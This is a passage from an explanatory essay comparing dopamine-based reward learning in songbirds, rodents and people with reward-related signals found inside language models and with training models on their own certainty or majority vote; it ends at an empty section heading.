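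Kasdin and colleagues also accept that their measurements do not prove that dopamine causes the learning, but other experiments suggest that it does. According to *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, young zebra finches copy their tutor poorly after researchers deplete the dopamine in Area X. In their preprint *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) report that dopamine pulses moved towards the start of the song as it matured, much as the error moves from a reward to the light that predicts it. When they blocked dopamine signalling at the start of the song in adult birds, the song gradually and severely deteriorated.

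### Where the bird's standard comes from

A young zebra finch hears an adult male sing, usually memorises the song by about 35 days of age, and then practises until it can reproduce it. A bird with a different tutor would aim for a different song, so the standard it practises against cannot be entirely innate.

It is more plausible that the finch's memory of its tutor's song has become part of the reward function than that the song has a learned value from predicting food or company. A learned value fades when the predicted reward stops coming, as the response to the light did in the earlier example. Kasdin and colleagues separated their birds from their parents at about 47 days, and the songs kept developing for more than a month. One adult in the study by Gadagkar and colleagues sang a single syllable 49,716 times in 23 days. An ordinary learned value would probably not survive so many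 unrewarded repetitions.

In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) propose how this could happen. They model a hearing area in the bird's brain that receives sound along with timing signals from the region that produces song. While the young bird listens to its tutor, connections in the area change until they cancel the tutor's sound at each moment, and the neurons fall quiet. When the bird later sings, the timing signals trigger the same cancellation. The neurons stay mostly quiet if the bird sings the right sound and fire if it doesn't, so their activity measures the mistake.

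The researchers tried four versions of this circuit. The one that best matched recordings from adult finches stored the song in connections to and from inhibitory neurons, which suppress the activity of other neurons. This version's error signal was good enough to train a simple agent to copy a real finch's song. The model shows how an agent could acquire a reward function just by listening, without a score for its performance, though it doesn't show that birds learn this way.

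Evolution still plays a large part, because something has to connect a mismatch to a fall in dopamine and lead the bird to memorise a suitable song. *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation* describes experiments in which young finches copied a live tutor but not a loudspeaker. Only the live tutor's song caused dopamine release in HVC, a song area of the brain. When researchers stimulated this dopamine input during a recording, the birds learned from the recording too. Dopamine in HVC seems to control what the bird stores as its standard, rather like M in Backpropamine, while dopamine in Area X reflects how well the bird meets that standard. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* reports a similar separation between acquiring the standard and using it. Cutting one input to HVC before the bird heard its tutor disrupted song learning,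 but cutting it afterwards did not.

Some features of the standard do not come from the tutor. Makoto Araki and colleagues (2016) studied zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches. The young birds learned their foster parents' sounds but sang them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches.

The songbird is the clearest natural example of a change in where reward comes from. Evolution supplies the rule that the bird should match a memory, and a tutor supplies the memory. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the bird controls either one. However, its circumstances can change what its dopamine responds to. Andrea Roeser and colleagues (2023) found that when a male sang to a female, his dopamine responses to mistakes in his song weakened, and dopamine in Area X responded instead to calls she made during the song.

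### Dopamine without a task

Dopamine also varies in animals that are not practising anything. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* describes mice that explored an open space with no task, cues or food. Their behaviour consisted of units of movement that each lasted less than a second. When dopamine in part of the striatum was higher during a unit, the mouse used that unit more often over the next few minutes. Artificial stimulation had similar effects. The mice also put movements together as if to maximise dopamine.

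This looks like reinforcement learning, but the reward function is unknown. The dopamine could reflect novelty, the ease of a movement, or an error in predicting the movement itself, like the signal Greenstreet and colleagues found in the tail of the striatum. Without a candidate like the bird's tutor song, we cannot say what shaped this reward. The experiment shows that behavior can be reinforced internally even when the environment gives no reward.

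### Learning to raise one's own dopamine

Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward*, tested whether mice could learn to change their dopamine. They first measured dopamine in the cortex of untrained mice and found spontaneous impulses about once every 100 seconds. They then made a reward depend on the dopamine measurement, so a mouse had to change its dopamine to receive the reward.

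By the second daily session, the mice produced more and larger dopamine impulses, and they reliably produced them before the reward arrived. When Foo and colleagues stopped the rewards, these changes reversed. The mice had learned to control their dopamine, but they still needed an outside reward to keep doing it.

Kleinfeld (2021), in *Research with dopamine in mice challenging theories of reward and learning*, presents the result as evidence against the view that dopamine changes only in response to cues from outside the brain. The result does count against that view, but it is much weaker evidence that the mice could reward themselves. In this experiment, a dopamine impulse served as an action, like pressing a lever, which the mice produced to get a separate reward. If the impulses had been rewarding enough by themselves, the mice could have kept producing them without that reward. The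 mice may also have raised their dopamine indirectly, by becoming excited or making some small movement. That would still be control, but only in the way a person controls their heart rate by running upstairs.

In *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016) asked volunteers in a brain scanner to motivate themselves and measured activity in the VTA. Before training, the strategies the volunteers chose did not consistently raise this activity. They then trained with live feedback on their own VTA activity. Afterwards they could raise it without the feedback, compared with their resting level, their performance before training and control groups. According to Hakimi, MacInnes and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal structure of learning to regulate ventral tegmental area*, people did this by imagining motivating things of their own choosing.

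The volunteers therefore kept this control after the feedback stopped, although the test does not show how long the ability would last. Outside influence also remained, because the volunteers were following the researchers' instructions, and succeeding was probably satisfying in itself. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine, and the VTA contains other neurons besides those that release dopamine. Duke Today (2016) reports that the team had not tested whether the training changed anyone's behaviour.

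Such a test would show whether people had learned to control their reward or only activity in a part of the brain. Trained volunteers could raise their VTA activity just after seeing one of two unfamiliar pictures, chosen by a computer. A comparison group would instead imagine something equally vivid but unexciting after the chosen picture. If only the first group later preferred that picture, their VTA activity would have worked as a teaching signal. But the preference might also arise because they associated the picture with pleasant thoughts.

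### Rats at the lever

In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats control their reward signal directly by connecting a lever to electrodes in their brains. The rats learned to press the lever for bursts of current and kept pressing without being given food. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that some mice kept pressing to stimulate their dopamine neurons even when each stimulation came with a shock to the feet.

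Di Domenico and Ryan (2017) point out in *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* that stimulated rats sniffed and searched their surroundings frantically, more like curious animals than animals enjoying a meal. This fits Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking.

The animals also didn't need to understand the arrangement. In *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, a particular spontaneous movement, rather than a lever press, triggered stimulation of a mouse's dopamine neurons. At first the mice repeated that movement more often, along with similar movements and whatever they had done in the few seconds before. With repetition they narrowed their behaviour to the movement that worked. Like the robot that learns only from actions it has tried, they had to come across the effective movement by accident.

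Olds and Milner's rats had far more control over their reinforcement than the songbirds did, but the origin of their reward function had not changed. Their liking for food and water was presumably the same as before, and the electric current bypassed it. This is the nearest thing in animals to wireheading, and it depended on researchers building the electrode, the lever and the wire between them. Foo's mice had no such wire, and their dopamine returned to its usual levels when the rewards stopped. Brains may be arranged so that an animal cannot easily produce a strong teaching signal at will, which would make sense because an animal that could do so would look after itself badly.

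### Goals as a source of reward

People can make an outcome matter by aiming for it. A dart landing in the double sixteen doesn't matter to most people, but it is a small triumph for someone who has just said they will hit it.

Samuel McDougle and colleagues (2022) told volunteers which unfamiliar abstract image to aim for, and the volunteers then had to learn which choices led to it. The images had no history of reward, yet people learned from them much as they learn from points. Brain scans showed reward-like signals in regions connected with dopamine, and activity in the prefrontal cortex suggested that deliberate control helped to produce these signals. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, cite the study as evidence that a person can give value to an abstract goal after seeing it only once.

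Molinaro and Collins use goals to explain a mistake people made in one of the experiments they reanalysed. In it, 800 people learned by trial and error to choose between pairs of symbols. In some pairs, one symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the other gave 10 points 25% of the time. Other pairs had the same chances but gave only 1 point. One later pair combined the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, with the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. People chose the symbol worth more only 42% of the time.

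The proposed explanation is that people learn from a mixture of two rewards:

reward = ω × (goal reached) + (1 − ω) × (points)

The first term is an intrinsic reward of 1 if the person made the best choice available and 0 otherwise. The weight ω sets how much this success counts compared with the points, from 0 (only points count) to 1 (only success counts).

We can see how this produces the mistake by putting the points on the same scale, so that 10 points count as 1 and 1 point counts as 0.1. If people also treat any points as success, the two symbols acquire the following values over many trials.

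| Symbol | Value if ω = 0 | Value if ω = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points, 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 point, 75% of the time | 0.075 | 0.45 |

The average ω in the experiment was 0.56. In this simplified version, anyone with an ω above about 0.26 prefers the wrong symbol. People in the experiment with a higher ω made this mistake more often. The average ω was higher when people could see what the other symbol would have given (0.60, compared with 0.53), perhaps because it was easier to tell whether they had reached their goal.

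Another explanation is that the brain rescales rewards to the range on offer, so that the top prize in any pair counts as 1:

reward = (points − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This also predicts the mistake. The two accounts differ more clearly with three options, worth 14, 50 and 86 points. Rescaling gives the middle option a reward of (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. If missing the best option counts as failure, the goal account gives the middle option no intrinsic reward, which leaves only (1 − 0.56) × 0.5 = 0.22 on the same scale. Molinaro and Collins ran a new preregistered experiment with options of these sizes, and the goal account described people's choices better, both in that experiment and in a repeat with different volunteers. Its advantage was less decisive in the reanalysed experiment with 800 people, where the goal account best described about 34% of participants and the rescaling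 account about 19%.

Goals take only seconds to change what a person finds rewarding, much less time than a tutor takes to change a songbird's reward function. But the researchers chose the goals in these experiments, and reaching one might have been rewarding only because it meant doing the task well. If so, the brain would have worked out the goal's value on the spot, as the rats' brains do for the salty lever, and the reward function would not have changed.

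The experiments also leave open how freely people can choose their goals. If people could choose any goal and find it rewarding to reach, they could be happy all day by aiming to blink and then blinking. Most people would presumably not find this rewarding, which suggests that a goal has to meet some other standard for reaching it to be rewarding.

### When payment weakens interest

External rewards may weaken internal ones. The psychologist Harry Harlow found that rhesus monkeys would play with mechanical puzzles without any external reward. Di Domenico and Ryan recount that when he introduced a reward for playing, the monkeys later handled the puzzles less than monkeys that had never received one. In 1971, Edward Deci reported that students who had earned money for solving puzzles also spent less of their free time on them once the payment stopped. Psychologists call this the undermining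 effect.

Deci and Richard Ryan explain it by people's need for autonomy, the feeling that their actions are their own. Payment makes people feel that someone else is directing them, and the activity becomes less interesting. Consistent with this, Di Domenico and Ryan report that deadlines and surveillance generally reduce interest, while choice and positive feedback increase it.

Critics such as Judy Cameron and David Pierce have argued that the effect is limited to particular kinds of reward. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. Payment reduced the time people freely spent on a task by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, depending on what they had to do to earn it, while praise, which is also an outside reward, increased it by 0.33. These effects are modest. Morris, Grehl and colleagues (2022), in *On what motivates us*, also cite studies in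 which an outside reward increased interest, but they think evidence is growing that paying people for their performance undermines it.

Kou Murayama and colleagues (2010) looked for the effect in the brain. Volunteers played an enjoyable game in which they tried to stop a stopwatch as close as possible to five seconds. One group earned money for each success and the other did not. In a second round, nobody earned money for success. The striatum's response to success then fell sharply in the group that had been paid, but not in the other. The paid group also played less during a few minutes of free time. Each group had only 14 people, but the result suggests that success itself had become less rewarding for those who had been paid.

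The drop in interest might also have been disappointment. Suppose success is worth 2 to a player and the payment adds 3, so the player comes to expect 5. The first unpaid success then gives a prediction error of 2 − 5 = −3, even though it is still worth 2. If disappointment is the cause, interest should recover as the player stops expecting money, whereas a change in the reward function should last. A second test some weeks later would help distinguish the two explanations.

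Payment could also suppress an intrinsic reward without changing its formula. Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013), in *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, simulated an agent with two systems, one that plans and one that acts from habit. Only the planning system receives an intrinsic reward, for improving its knowledge of the task. The agent plans when

value of better information > average reward × time needed to plan

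Suppose planning gives an agent better information, worth 0.2 in reward, but takes half a unit of time. If the average reward is 0.1 per unit of time, the agent gives up 0.05 by planning, so planning is worthwhile. If payment raises the average to 1, the agent would give up 0.5, so it acts from habit and misses the intrinsic reward. Simulated agents that were paid at first were later less active than agents that were never paid, as in Deci's experiment. The undermining effect is therefore good evidence that outside rewards can influence intrinsic ones, but it does not by itself show that payment changes a person's reward function.

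### Making other people's demands one's own

Reward can also appear to move in the other direction, when people come to care about something that others first made them do. Ryan and Deci call this internalisation and describe it in stages. For example, a girl whose parents make her practise the violin might at first do it to avoid losing her screen time. Later she practises because she would feel guilty if she stopped, and then because she thinks playing well is worth the effort. Finally, being a musician becomes part of how she sees herself. Ryan and Deci think people are more likely to go through these stages if they feel competent, have some choice, and feel close to the people who make the demands.

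They still call the motivation extrinsic at the final stage, even though it has become entirely the girl's own, because she practises for something beyond the practice. It would be intrinsic only if she enjoyed the playing itself.

Internalisation changes where a motive comes from, since the girl might have cared about football if she had grown up with other parents. Whether it changes her reward function is harder to establish. Her guilt could be a new penalty in its own right, or a prediction of disapproval, which she has always disliked. The songbird's standard survives tens of thousands of repetitions without a tutor, but guilt that persists without the parents present would not settle the question, because a person can imagine their disapproval. Much of the evidence for the stages comes from questionnaires about people's reasons for acting, which cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

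Like the football supporters, the girl has only slow and indirect control over what she enjoys. She can choose music she likes, pieces that are just within her ability and a teacher who lets her have a say, and over a few years these choices may change what she finds rewarding. She could also promise herself chocolate for every half-hour of practice. She may then do more practice this month, but if the undermining effect applies to rewards people give themselves, she may want to play less when the chocolate runs out.

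## Reward-related signals found inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of its neural network produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the hidden state. Researchers can read all of these numbers, which they can't do with the cells of a finch's brain, but they still have to work out what the numbers represent. They often train a probe, a small separate network that learns to estimate a quantity, such as the chance that the model will answer correctly, from the hidden states. If the probe does well on new examples, the hidden states contain information about that quantity, though the model itself may not use it.

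Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used probes to look for counterparts of V and δ. They report that a few units (single positions in the hidden state) carry most of the information about each, and they call the two groups "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". They say the names describe an analogy in computational role and don't establish a biological correspondence.

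### The value probe

Xu and colleagues treat the language model as an agent. Its situation is the question plus everything it has written so far, its action is the next token, and the reward r is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The value V is then the probability that the model will answer correctly if it continues from its current situation.

To explain why a model might represent V at all, they point to an equation for an ideal agent that keeps some randomness in its choices:

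log π(a|s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / τ

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, Q(s, a) is the value of that action, and τ sets how random the choices are. Since policy and value are linked, a good policy might contain information about value. That information is limited, because the policy depends only on the difference between Q and V. An agent whose two options are worth 0.9 and 0.8 makes the same choices as one whose options are worth 0.2 and 0.1, although the second is in a much worse position. Xu and colleagues offer the argument only as motivation.

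The value probe takes the hidden state from one layer and outputs an estimate of the value V. Training minimizes the probe's prediction errors from token to token, with the reward r arriving only after the last token. The language model itself doesn't change.

The researchers then tested how many units the probe needs. They ranked its inputs by the total size of the weights leading from each one and removed the lowest-ranked. The probe predicted success about as well with roughly 1% of the units (about 40 in a layer of 4,000) as with all of them. The paper reports "less than 1%", but the most severe pruning setting it lists leaves exactly 1%.

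The predictions are moderately good. Xu and colleagues measured them by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a question the model will answer correctly than to one it will get wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Before the model began its answer, the AUC averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the probe on both sets. The probe may therefore be partly detecting simple signs of difficulty. The comparison also favours the probe, because its reported results use whichever pruning ratio worked best. At the end of the answer, when the probe has more information to use, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

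Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created these units. The researchers compared Qwen-2.5-7B with two versions of it that had later received reinforcement learning. About 44% of the units in the original model's top 1% were also in the top 1% of each trained version, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

### Silencing the value units

To test whether the model needs these units, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer to zero and gave the model MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of them. The table shows the percentage the model solved after they zeroed the value units, the same number of random units, or units picked by Wanda, a standard method of finding the most important parts of a network.

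| Layer | Value units | Random units | Units picked by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 65.8 |

In layer 2, the researchers also tested other kinds of question. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on school-level mathematics and from 82.2% to 66.2% on multiple-choice science questions. Factual recall hardly changed, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues suggest that the units may be specifically related to reward.

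The length of the answers could also explain this difference. Suppose the damage gives every step of an answer a 1% chance of going wrong. A one-step answer would be correct 99% of the time, but a 100-step solution only about 37% of the time. Solving a mathematics problem takes more steps than recalling a fact, so general damage could look like damage to reasoning. A fairer test would compare reasoning answers with factual answers of the same length.

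It is also odd that losing an estimate of success in layer 5 left the model almost unable to solve problems, since solving a problem doesn't seem to require predicting whether the attempt will succeed. The model may rely on the estimate at every step, or the same units may also have other functions.

Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different answers might pick out different units. The value units might also overlap with the few units whose activity is unusually large, and silencing those can damage a model whatever they represent. Several checks in layer 2 count against this overlap as the explanation. Silencing units chosen for their extreme activity or influence lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value units. Xu and colleagues did not report the same set of checks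 for layer 5, where the effect was largest.

### The error probe

For the second probe, Xu and colleagues needed to know how much each step of a solution changed the model's chance of reaching a correct answer. They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model complete the solution many times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct completions is an estimate of V at that point, and the change from one paragraph to the next is an estimate of δ. For example, if 3 out of 10 completions are correct before a paragraph and 8 out of 10 after it, the paragraph's δ is about 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

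The error probe learned to predict this number from the average hidden state over the paragraph. Pruning its inputs again had little effect on accuracy, so Xu and colleagues called the remaining inputs "dopamine neurons". In their illustrations, one unit in layer 5 peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. This pattern broke down when they silenced the 20% of units in earlier layers that mattered most to the value probe, but changed little when they silenced a random 20%.

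After pruning, the probe's accuracy was low on average. In one model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors was 0.281 across all layers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The researchers also trained and evaluated the probe only on paragraphs where δ was above 0.3 or below −0.3, so a probe could score above zero just by distinguishing large gains from large losses. When they lowered the threshold to 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.152. Dopamine neurons also respond to small surprises, so the comparison with them would be stronger if the probe could predict the small errors at ordinary steps.

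The probe was still useful for choosing between steps. After each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates for the next one, and the researchers kept the candidate with the highest predicted error. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved with this method and four others.

| How the next step was chosen | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error probe | 79.6 | 82.7 | 54.6 | 72.3 |
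| Model's own estimate that the candidate is correct | 78.7 | 76.0 | 47.2 | 67.3 |
| At random | 77.3 | 74.8 | 46.3 | 66.1 |
| Majority vote over complete answers | 64.8 | 76.0 | 54.2 | 65.0 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 72.2 | 78.7 | 41.7 | 64.2 |

The probe beat the next best method by 5 points on average, but its lead over the best alternative for each model was smaller, at 0.9, 4.0 and 0.4 points. The researchers had also used the layer that worked best. The probe's main advantage is that it did well with all three models, while each alternative did poorly with at least one. A probe trained on MATH500 also raised Llama's accuracy on a different set of mathematics problems to 94.4%, compared with 90.7% for random choice.

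All these results come from tasks with answers that a program can check, and from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but do not report its results.

### Carrying an error signal and learning from it

If the probe is right, some units in a language model carry information similar to what dopamine neurons carry. But the evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal also includes experiments in which artificially triggered bursts in those neurons changed what animals later did. Xu and colleagues silenced the value units and measured how well the model solved problems, and they used the error probe to pick steps, but neither experiment tested whether the units change what the model learns.

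Standard language model training gives such units no special role in learning. A separate program or another model scores the answer, and the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the weights. In the REINFORCE rule, R would be that score, and no term uses the activity of a particular unit as an error. The "dopamine" units affect the adjustment only as all other units do, by helping to produce the answer. Unlike M in Backpropamine, a prediction error during a conversation cannot change the model's connections, however large the error is.

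A model with fixed weights can still learn within a prompt, as the recurrent networks of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues did within a task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement learning tasks in prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates hidden states into many features of which only a few are active at once, and found features that closely matched δ. Intervening on these features changed how the model later computed errors and action values. This is the best evidence so far of a teaching role in a language model, because the error seems to help form the values the model learns from the prompt. However, this learning lasts only as long as the prompt.

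Llama had learned only to predict the next token, so these features did not come from training on reward. Training on text written by people may be enough to produce them, since predicting what someone will write next often requires recognizing whether their plan is working.

### Confidence, correctness and valence

Several other groups have found signals that resemble V more than δ. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to judge the intermediate answers that models reach while reasoning. The probe could often predict that an answer would be correct before the model had finished writing it. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high enough cut the amount of text by 24% without reducing accuracy. The model had kept reasoning after reaching a correct answer, even though its hidden states contained the information it needed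 to stop.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, meaning a pattern of activity across many units. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activity just before the player satisfies the rule from the average just after. On mathematics problems, activity along this direction dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Pushing the activity lower made the model doubt itself more often, and pushing it higher made it press on. The model therefore uses this signal, at least to decide whether to persist.

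Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one word, such as "grapefruit", over several others. The preferred word produced the highest activity along the direction in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. This resembles the light that gains value because food follows it, but the training caused the change in the signal, so the result doesn't show that the signal can cause training. The direction doesn't seem to measure how desirable a word is, because raising activity along it on one of the options in the user's message did not make the model choose that option more often.

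Valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state, has attracted more attention because it may bear on whether language models can suffer. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews this work and asks whether any of the signals function as valence does in animals, leaving aside whether the models feel anything. In one of the studies, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained a small model to find one emoji in a maze and avoid another. The difference in internal activity between good and bad results gave a direction that also tracked success on unrelated tasks. Pushing activity towards the bad end made the model express self-doubt and refuse more requests. This also happened in copies that had not been trained on the maze, so the training had apparently used a direction that already existed. Williams points out that the reward in this experiment came from outside and changed the weights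 directly, and that nobody has shown the internal signal updating the model's values or policy.

Some of these findings replicate across models better than others. Researchers at Anthropic derived patterns for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main dimension on which the patterns differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller open models, but in one the dimension was strong in the early layers and collapsed in the later ones. *Do bots feel bad?* also describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracked which tasks a model prefers. Pushing activity along this direction changed the choices of a model with 27 billion parameters but had no effect in one with 122 billion. Removing the direction left ordinary choices almost unchanged,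 so it is at most part of how the model chooses. A related claim, that models can detect concepts researchers insert into their hidden states, also failed a test described in *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*.

Some reward-related information is spread across the network rather than concentrated in a few units. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, studied how Gemma-2-9B chooses between options described as causing pain or pleasure, and found that the effects were spread over several parts of the network. *Negative Before Positive* reports that the open models in its study process bad news in early layers and good news in middle to late ones. Pain, good news and the chance of solving a problem are different quantities, so these results don't contradict Xu and colleagues. But they make it risky to speak of a single reward system in language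 models, which the word "subsystem" might suggest.

### How to test for a teaching role

The experiments on rats suggest a way to test whether a model learns from an error signal within a prompt. Suppose a model with fixed weights chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, A and B, and sees each payout in the prompt. Researchers first use separate games to find units that may carry the error signal. In a new game, they wait until the model has chosen A and received exactly the payout it expected, then raise the activity of those units once. If the model learns from that activity, it should choose A more often from then on, as if A had paid more than it did. With a step size of 0.2, an added error of 0.5 should raise the estimated value of A from 0.5 to 0.6. Raising the units' activity after a choice of B should make the model favour B.

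A push of equal size to other units, or to the same units between rounds, should have little effect. The researchers should also ask the model what A paid. If it now reports a higher payout, the push may have changed r instead of acting as δ. The reverse test would cancel the units' response to a surprising payout. The model should then report the payout correctly but fail to adjust its later choices.

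Showing that the units provide a learning signal over the course of training is harder. Researchers could hold the units at their average activity during training while an outside program scored the answers as usual. But if learning slowed, the reason might be that the model needs the units to solve problems at all, as the silencing experiments suggest.

Engineers could instead have the training algorithm use the signal as a reward. The signal would then certainly affect learning, but only because they had connected it, as with Olds and Milner's lever. It might also work poorly as a reward. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, a small experiment posted on a forum, reports a direction in the hidden states that correlated at about 0.5 with correct answers. Using it as the training reward left the model less accurate than training on correct answers alone, apparently because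 the direction also reflected the length, style and difficulty of the text. A reward built from sparse features of the same signal did 11 percentage points better than the raw direction, though this was a single run with 100 test questions.

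## Language models trained on their own reward

Engineers can train a language model on its own signals without finding value or error units inside it. They can instead calculate a reward from the answers the model writes or from the probability it gives to each token. Several research groups did this in 2025, mostly with mathematics problems, and their models improved at first.

### From human ratings to the model's own judgement

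In early methods, people compared a model's answers and said which they preferred. Asking someone about every answer was slow, so researchers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. The language model then learned from the reward model's scores. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a network computes the reward, but human opinion shaped the reward function. For mathematics and programming, engineers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs the code.

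In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues used a language model's own grades to train it, instead of a separate reward model. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, graded them, and then trained to prefer the ones it had graded higher. Because the same network wrote and graded the answers, training could change how it graded as well as how it wrote. They focused mainly on instruction following, where there is often no single right answer. Most of the methods that followed in 2025 dealt with mathematics, so researchers could compare them directly with training on checked answers.

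### Reward from certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a model's certainty as its only reward. Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Their measure, self-certainty, is high when these probabilities are very unequal:

u = −(1/nK) × Σ_i Σ_j log(K × p_ij)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, K is the size of the vocabulary, and p_ij is the probability the model gave to vocabulary token j when it wrote the i-th token. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If each has a probability of 0.25, u is 0. If one has 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, u is 0.43. If one has 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, u is 2.08. The value of u does not depend on whether the most likely token is a good one.

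For each problem, the model writes seven answers. The training program calculates u for each answer and compares it with the rest of the group:

A = (u − average u in the group) / (standard deviation of u in the group)

An algorithm called GRPO then makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. It also penalizes the model for moving too far from the original. The group average serves as the expected reward, so A resembles a prediction error, although the training program computes A outside the network.

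Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. For comparison, they also trained it with two other rewards, one for giving its own most common answer and one for giving the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests (MATH500 and GSM8K), a programming test (LiveCodeBench) and a test of predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O).

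| Test | Before training | Self-certainty | Most common answer | Checked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6 | 41.6 | 29.9 | 34.1 |

In mathematics, training on self-certainty produced about three-quarters of the gain from training on checked answers, and it did better than checked answers on the programming tests. The model had reached 61.8% on MATH500 after ten updates, and further training did not improve that score.

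### Reward from agreement

Another approach is to ask a model the same question many times and reward the most common answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call this test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions of the test it is about to take, without seeing the answers. The reward is

R = 1 if the answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0

The model writes 64 answers to each question for the vote and trains on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, already trained extensively in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zuo and colleagues also trained the model on the correct answers to MATH500, which would normally count as cheating, to see how much it could possibly gain. The model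 did almost as well when it trained on the majority vote instead.

A wrong answer can also win the vote. Suppose a model is asked how many degrees a regular pentagon must turn before it looks the same again. The right answer is 72, but of the model's ten answers, five are 360, three are 72, one is 36 and one is 108. The five answers of 360 get a reward of 1, and the three right answers get 0. Suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of the rewarded answer by 1.65, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. The last column shows what would happen if a program rewarded the right answer instead.

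| Round | Share of 360, majority reward | Share of 72, majority reward | Share of 72, checked reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 62% | 23% | 41% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 54% |
| 3 | 82% | 11% | 66% |

With the majority reward, the model becomes steadily more confident and less accurate. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in real training, where the model is rewarded for a popular wrong answer and that answer's share of the vote grows.

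Zuo and colleagues explain why the method can work even when the vote is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the most common answer was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those the correct answer would have given. The model's mistakes were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers. If 17 out of 100 answers are the same wrong answer and the other 83 are different wrong answers, those 83 correctly get a reward of 0.

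This explanation is incomplete, because training on such a question reinforces only the 17 wrong answers. The improvement must come from questions where the vote is right, or from general skills that help with every question. One of those skills may be finishing within the token limit. On the easiest problems in MATH500, a smaller model wrote 2,339 tokens on average before training, with a limit of 3,072, and got 25.9% right. After training it wrote 624 tokens and got 71.2% right. Some of its earlier failures were probably unfinished answers.

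Training a model on its own majority vote can still make it more accurate than that vote originally was. In one experiment, the small model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. The pentagon example doesn't show this because it covers only one question, and in a real network, practice on one question can change the answers to others.

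### Gains that later reverse

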